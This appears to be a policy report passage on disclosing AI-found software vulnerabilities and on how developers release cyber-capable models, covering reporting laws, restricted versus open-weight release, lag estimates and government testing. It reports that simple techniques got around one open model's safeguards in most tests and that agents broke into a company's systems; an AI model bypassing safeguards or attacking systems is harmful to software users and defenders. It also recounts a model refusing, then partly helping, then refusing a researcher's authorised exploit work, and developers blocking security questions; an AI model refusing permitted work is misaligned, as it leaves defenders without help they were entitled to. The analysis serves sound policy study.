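But naming the tool publicly before a fix exists would help others repeat the search. Finders may also want to keep their methods from competitors, and companies have an incentive to use the credit as advertising. The finder can easily avoid the first problem by naming the tool to the maintainer immediately and adding it to the public record after the fix. Disclosing the tool seems the easiest of the five changes to make, and it would provide evidence for deciding on the others.

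### What the law requires

All of these rules are voluntary. The main legal duties to report flaws fall on companies that supply software, so they mostly don't apply to an independent researcher or an AI lab that finds a flaw in someone else's product.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

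This duty doesn't apply to a flaw that an agent has found but nobody has exploited, so the Act has little effect on an embargo unless attackers start using the flaw before the embargo ends. A company selling a product that contained the faulty PHP code would have had a day to warn the authorities once it had reliable evidence of a successful attack. It is less clear whether an attempt alone, like the one Amazon recorded, would count.

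China's rules on flaws in network products, in force since 1 September 2021, go much further. Suppliers must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it. Finders generally may not publish details before the supplier has a fix, and may not share information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the supplier.

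If an embargo includes a supplier covered by these rules, the Chinese government will therefore soon learn of the flaw too. The ministry can use the information to protect Chinese networks, but knowledge of an unfixed flaw is also valuable for espionage. Bulk discovery increases this risk because it could add hundreds of unfixed flaws to one government's collection.

In the United States, researchers worry instead about whether they can use AI models for this work at all. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. By August 2026, four of them were law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None contained a safe harbour for AI-assisted research, meaning a rule that protects people who do such research in good faith and with permission.

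The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage or dozens of deaths or serious injuries. They don't make researchers liable for anything, and no authorised test comes close to causing that much harm. Disclose.io is concerned that developers will respond by blocking more security questions, because a model that can help with a harmless test could also help with an attack. Disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference, and AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed.

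Connecticut's law is the most helpful to researchers because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed. A test the owner has approved is therefore not an attack. But the AI developer may still not let its model help with the test, and the researcher may then be unable to confirm a flaw before reporting it.

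## Whether to publish and release the capability itself

Researchers can use AI to confirm a flaw only if developers make a suitable model available. A developer whose model is good at finding and exploiting flaws can disclose that ability, publish the evidence for it, share the datasets and tools behind it, or release the model itself. These choices have different benefits and risks, though debates about openness often treat them as one decision.

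| What the developer discloses | Main benefit | Main risk | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the ability exists | Maintainers and governments can prepare | Competitors and attackers learn what is possible | No |
| The evidence | Outsiders can check the claim | Details of unfixed flaws help attackers | No, but the details can wait for a fix |
| Datasets and tools | Others can test and improve their own systems | Others can train better attack agents | No |
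| The model, as a hosted service | Customers can search their own code | Some customers may attack other people's | Yes, by closing accounts |
| The model, as downloadable weights | Anyone can run and adapt it in private | Nobody can monitor its use | No |

A developer can disclose a capability and the evidence for it without releasing the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card about Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic disclosed the model's ability and much of the evidence but gave only selected partners access to the model.

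### How developers released capable models in 2026

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, giving Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but it wanted customers to be able to use equally capable models eventually. It would first try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

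By October, Anthropic was restricting what its models would help with more than who could use them. Its ordinary customers get models with classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access, to have less of their work blocked. In November, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is available by application to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

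In February, OpenAI started checking the identity of users who wanted help with sensitive security work, beginning with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also offers defenders a special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI made that model more capable and more permissive in June.

Companies base release decisions partly on thresholds they set in advance. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during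 development too.

A threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to invent a convenient standard after it has seen the results. But Lbath and colleagues point out that labs mostly test their own models against these thresholds, so the company selling a model usually decides whether it has reached the threshold. In its Glasswing announcement, Anthropic justifies the restriction by what the model could do and doesn't mention a threshold.

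Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on 28 August. The model card describes the model's cyber ability as "emergent" and faster to develop than expected, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, so the company should have expected an improvement, though perhaps not such a large one.

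### The case for restricting a model first

Anthropic argues for Glasswing on the assumption that restriction will eventually fail. It expects similar abilities to spread to other models, including some from less cautious developers, so it wants defenders to have time to search and repair their code first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar argument in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the gap between the best closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders.

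Glasswing's partners used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

One objection is that a single company can't hold back an ability that its competitors are about to reach. Within weeks of the Glasswing announcement, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gained time only as long as OpenAI also limited what its own model would do.

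In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that the attention to Mythos was misplaced. He says no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so attackers might gain more from a moderately capable model that they can run privately and use at every stage of an attack than from a model that is brilliant at writing exploits. This is a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but a weaker reason to abandon it, because attackers with a good general assistant would be even more dangerous if they could also write better exploits.

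### How far behind are open-weight models?

The delay gained by restricting a model depends on how soon anyone can download a similar one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests open-weight models against American ones. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, which is based on an index combining several benchmarks. The Decoder reports an estimate by Lyptus Research based on time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can handle by how long the task would take a person.

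| Source | What it compares | Open-weight delay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with closed models | About 4 months |
| CAISI's later test, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 with the best US models | About 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 with closed models | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 with closed models | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Time horizons on attack tasks | 5.7 months |
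| Barry | GLM-5.3 with closed models, on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, benchmarks | Record scores on 12 security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, real software | First documented unattended discovery | 10 to 14 months |

The longest estimates, 10 to 14 months, come from Lbath and colleagues. Unlike the other estimates, theirs date an ability from the first published case of someone using it on real software. An open-weight model may be capable on the day of its release, but somebody still has to build a harness for it, run it, wait for maintainers to confirm the flaws and publish the result. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound.

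The type of task also matters. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, while its longest published simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI is more confident in the results from the shorter tasks because it has many more of them.

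The choice of benchmarks can even change whether open-weight models appear further behind on cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cybersecurity and six months behind overall. Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity and four months behind overall. The two compared different models at different times, but that probably doesn't fully explain the opposite results. A difference of two or three months between estimates is therefore not very meaningful.

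Spending also affects what a model can do. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon grew from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it could process five times as much text. At list prices, a run of one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Comparing single runs may therefore understate what a cheap model can do for a fixed budget, although repetition doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

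GLM-5.3 is the most direct test of Anthropic's strategy. In Fasano and colleagues' browser-engine comparison, it succeeded 12% of the time, close to Mythos Preview's 14%. If each model made 410 independent attempts, chance alone could produce a difference of four or five percentage points, so the comparison can't show which model is better. The uncertainty is even greater if the attempts were repeated tries at a small number of flaws.

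By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was still behind two of the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at exploiting flaws. It had matched a model that Anthropic announced in April, but closed models had improved since then. Defenders with early access can therefore keep a lead over attackers who rely on open weights, but each new model gives them only a few months before attackers can use a similar one.

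### What a few months can buy

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, when some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The Zero Day Initiative's median time to a fix is usually 96 to 119 days. At that pace, a vendor that learned of a flaw on the day of the announcement would have left users 24 to 47 days to install the update before the weights were released. That is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself, but far too little for companies that need six months to update 90% of their machines.

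Many maintainers needed longer than 143 days to write a fix. By 2 November, outside maintainers had fixed 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, judging by Lbath and colleagues' figures, though many reports were recent. The head start helped organisations that could repair their own software quickly, such as Mozilla, much more than projects without paid staff. Anthropic could have improved the result by paying for more repair work, since the $4 million it donated was only 4% of the value of the free use it promised.

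Nobody has shown that restricting access reduces misuse. Lbath and colleagues looked for evidence and found that companies had introduced identity checks, but they found no measurement of the checks' effect. This is partly because the effect is hard to measure. An attacker whom Anthropic rejects may use another model or give up, and neither choice appears in any public record. Few reports of attacks name the model involved. Companies could at least publish how many applicants they reject and how often they catch approved users misusing a model.

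There is better evidence that safeguards can block requests. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product against its own, and more determined attackers may do better against Claude. The exact percentage hardly matters for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

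### The case for releasing widely

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few companies controlling them. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, while thousands of volunteers maintain software that other people depend on. These volunteers are the least able to hire an expert, so an agent could help them most.

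Niels Provos adds on the APNIC blog that safeguards can hinder defenders more than attackers. After finding the 18-year-old flaw in a common library, Provos asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a working exploit to judge how serious the flaw was. The model refused, then helped with part of the analysis, then refused again, whereas a well-funded attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model wouldn't have had to stop. By then Provos had enough evidence to rate the flaw as high severity.

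Provos compares this debate with earlier ones about Metasploit, a collection of exploits for testing systems, and AFL, a fuzzer. People worried about those tools too, but defenders ended up using them widely. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because AFL produces crashes that an expert has to interpret, whereas an agent can also do the interpreting. An agent therefore helps unskilled attackers more than a tool that only saves experts time.

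Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company under attack can't wait for a vendor to approve its application for access. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions of others.

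Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its methods within a week, which a hospital can't do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also warned about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if people accept that warning, just as Z.ai benefits if they accept the argument for openness.

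Open weights may also help small maintainers less than Z.ai suggests. Running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Provos ran its predecessor, GLM-5.1, on Z.ai's servers. A volunteer who has to rent a hosted model gets few of the privacy benefits of open weights, though competition between hosts may lower the price.

A developer can also give volunteer maintainers the results without the model, as Anthropic does with OSS Scanner. This gives attackers nothing to download, but it makes maintainers depend on a company that can end the service or choose which projects to scan. It also doesn't help a small firm that needs to search its own private code.

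The case for wide access is strong, but it mostly supports cheap, quickly approved access to hosted models. The strongest reason to publish weights is that some organisations can't send their code to anyone else or can't qualify for vetted access. A company that restricts its model should explain how it will serve them.

### Whether to announce the ability at all

A company could keep both the model and its abilities secret. One argument for doing so is that an announcement shows competitors what to aim for. Z.ai's decision to present GLM-5.3 as an answer to Mythos gives this some support. But GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks, far too soon for OpenAI to have copied the idea, so an announcement probably didn't start the race.

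Another argument is that such announcements are mainly advertising. A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell also tells customers how good the model is. Anthropic's announcement listed prices for partners who use up their free usage credits. Provos thought the announcement gave the model too much credit, and Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. The security company AISLE, which was also promoting its own product, claimed that its agents beat Mythos in several tests.

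An announcement can be both advertising and true, and readers can check it against the evidence. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles public evidence on the model, which was available because Anthropic and outside testers had published it. If Anthropic had kept the model secret, maintainers would still have received thousands of reports, but without knowing why, and governments would have had less reason to prepare. AISI says the jump in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings.

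The strongest argument for secrecy is that a developer could warn governments and major software makers privately. Secrecy might last a few weeks, but probably not long once about 50 organisations are using the model and fixing unusual numbers of flaws. It would also leave every other maintainer without a warning. Publishing the capability and the test results seems right in most cases, as long as the details of unfixed flaws stay private.

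Anyone who publishes results should also make clear what they measure. In the main task of the CyberGym benchmark, the agent receives a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, which is different from searching for an unknown one. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, less than a point above Fable 5, and KIberblick concluded that the model is first-class at finding flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites better evidence on how well agents find new flaws from the benchmark's own paper, in which agents produced 759 crashes and people confirmed only 9 zero-days from them.

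### Backing a claim about flaws that are still secret

A company that claims to have found thousands of unfixed flaws can't simply publish them as evidence. It can instead let outsiders examine a sample in confidence, as Anthropic did when security firms checked most of 1,752 findings and confirmed 90.6%. If the sample was random, its margin of error is about one and a half percentage points. A random sample of 100 would have had a margin of about six points, which is good enough for many purposes, and would have exposed far fewer flaws to people who might leak them. How the sample is chosen matters more than its size, so an outsider should choose it.

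In April, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash of the details of many flaws. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the document from its hash. The researcher who found the flaw in the picture library could have published the report's hash on 1 March and the report itself after the fix on 14 April. Anyone could then have calculated the report's hash, compared it with the published one, and confirmed that the researcher already had the report in March.

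The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real. Readers can confirm that only from the report and the fix. A company could also publish 1,000 hashes, reveal the 100 documents that turned out to be correct and never mention the rest, so readers should count the hashes that the company hasn't explained.

A hash of a very short document can reveal the document's contents. If the document contained only the name of a library and a type of flaw, with 10,000 possible libraries and 900 types, an attacker could calculate all nine million hashes on a laptop within seconds and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

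A public dashboard helps counter selective reporting because it can show how many findings a company has reported, withdrawn and seen fixed. Outsiders can calculate from Anthropic's dashboard that most of the vulnerabilities it reported remain unfixed, an unflattering result. The company still compiles the numbers itself, so a dashboard is most convincing if maintainers can check it against the reports they received. If the dashboard names projects before they have a fix, attackers can also use it to decide where to search.

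### Datasets and benchmarks

Publishing a dataset of old, repaired flaws reveals little about any one of them, since the fix is already public. The concern is that a large collection of flaws with working tests is good training material for agents. Such collections are scarce, so a published one saves other developers a lot of work. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on tasks in controlled environments, though it isn't clear whether any of those tasks came from public benchmarks.

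Some researchers choose to publish this kind of material. Lbath and colleagues recommend that defenders assume attackers have these abilities, and they have also released *CyberForge*, a paper on planting verified flaws in software to train security agents. Better training tasks could improve agents that repair software as well as agents that attack it. Such tasks could also let university groups study these agents without relying on a company's description of them.

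Benchmarks are harder to keep secret without losing their value. Outsiders can't tell whether a high score means much if only the developer can see the tasks, but if the tasks are public, the next model may have trained on the answers. Government institutes avoid some of this problem by keeping a set of tasks private and publishing the scores. AISI describes the types and difficulty of its tasks, which is enough to understand the results but not to train a model on the tasks.

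Releasing tests that only reproduce known flaws probably does more good than harm, because it allows independent checking, and well-funded attackers and AI companies can build their own tests. The case for releasing a complete system that turns new fixes into exploits is weaker, because it would save attackers much more work and researchers can describe the results without releasing the system.

### Government testing and powers over release

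Governments now test these models regularly. Twenty-two days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, CAISI completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and it published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own scores on one exploit benchmark rose similarly, from 24.4 for the old model to 54.4 for the new one.

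Defenders can learn from these tests what attackers can now do, but the tests came too late to affect the release. That is a serious weakness for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of some closed models, which their developers could still withdraw, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't seem to cover open ones.

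The European Commission has more formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model poses a systemic risk, which can include helping with large cyberattacks, its provider must assess and reduce that risk even if the weights are open. But the Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

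These powers work best on hosted services. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a hosted model, most EU customers would lose access at once. The same order for GLM-5.3 would require European companies to stop offering the model, but the copies people downloaded in August would still work.
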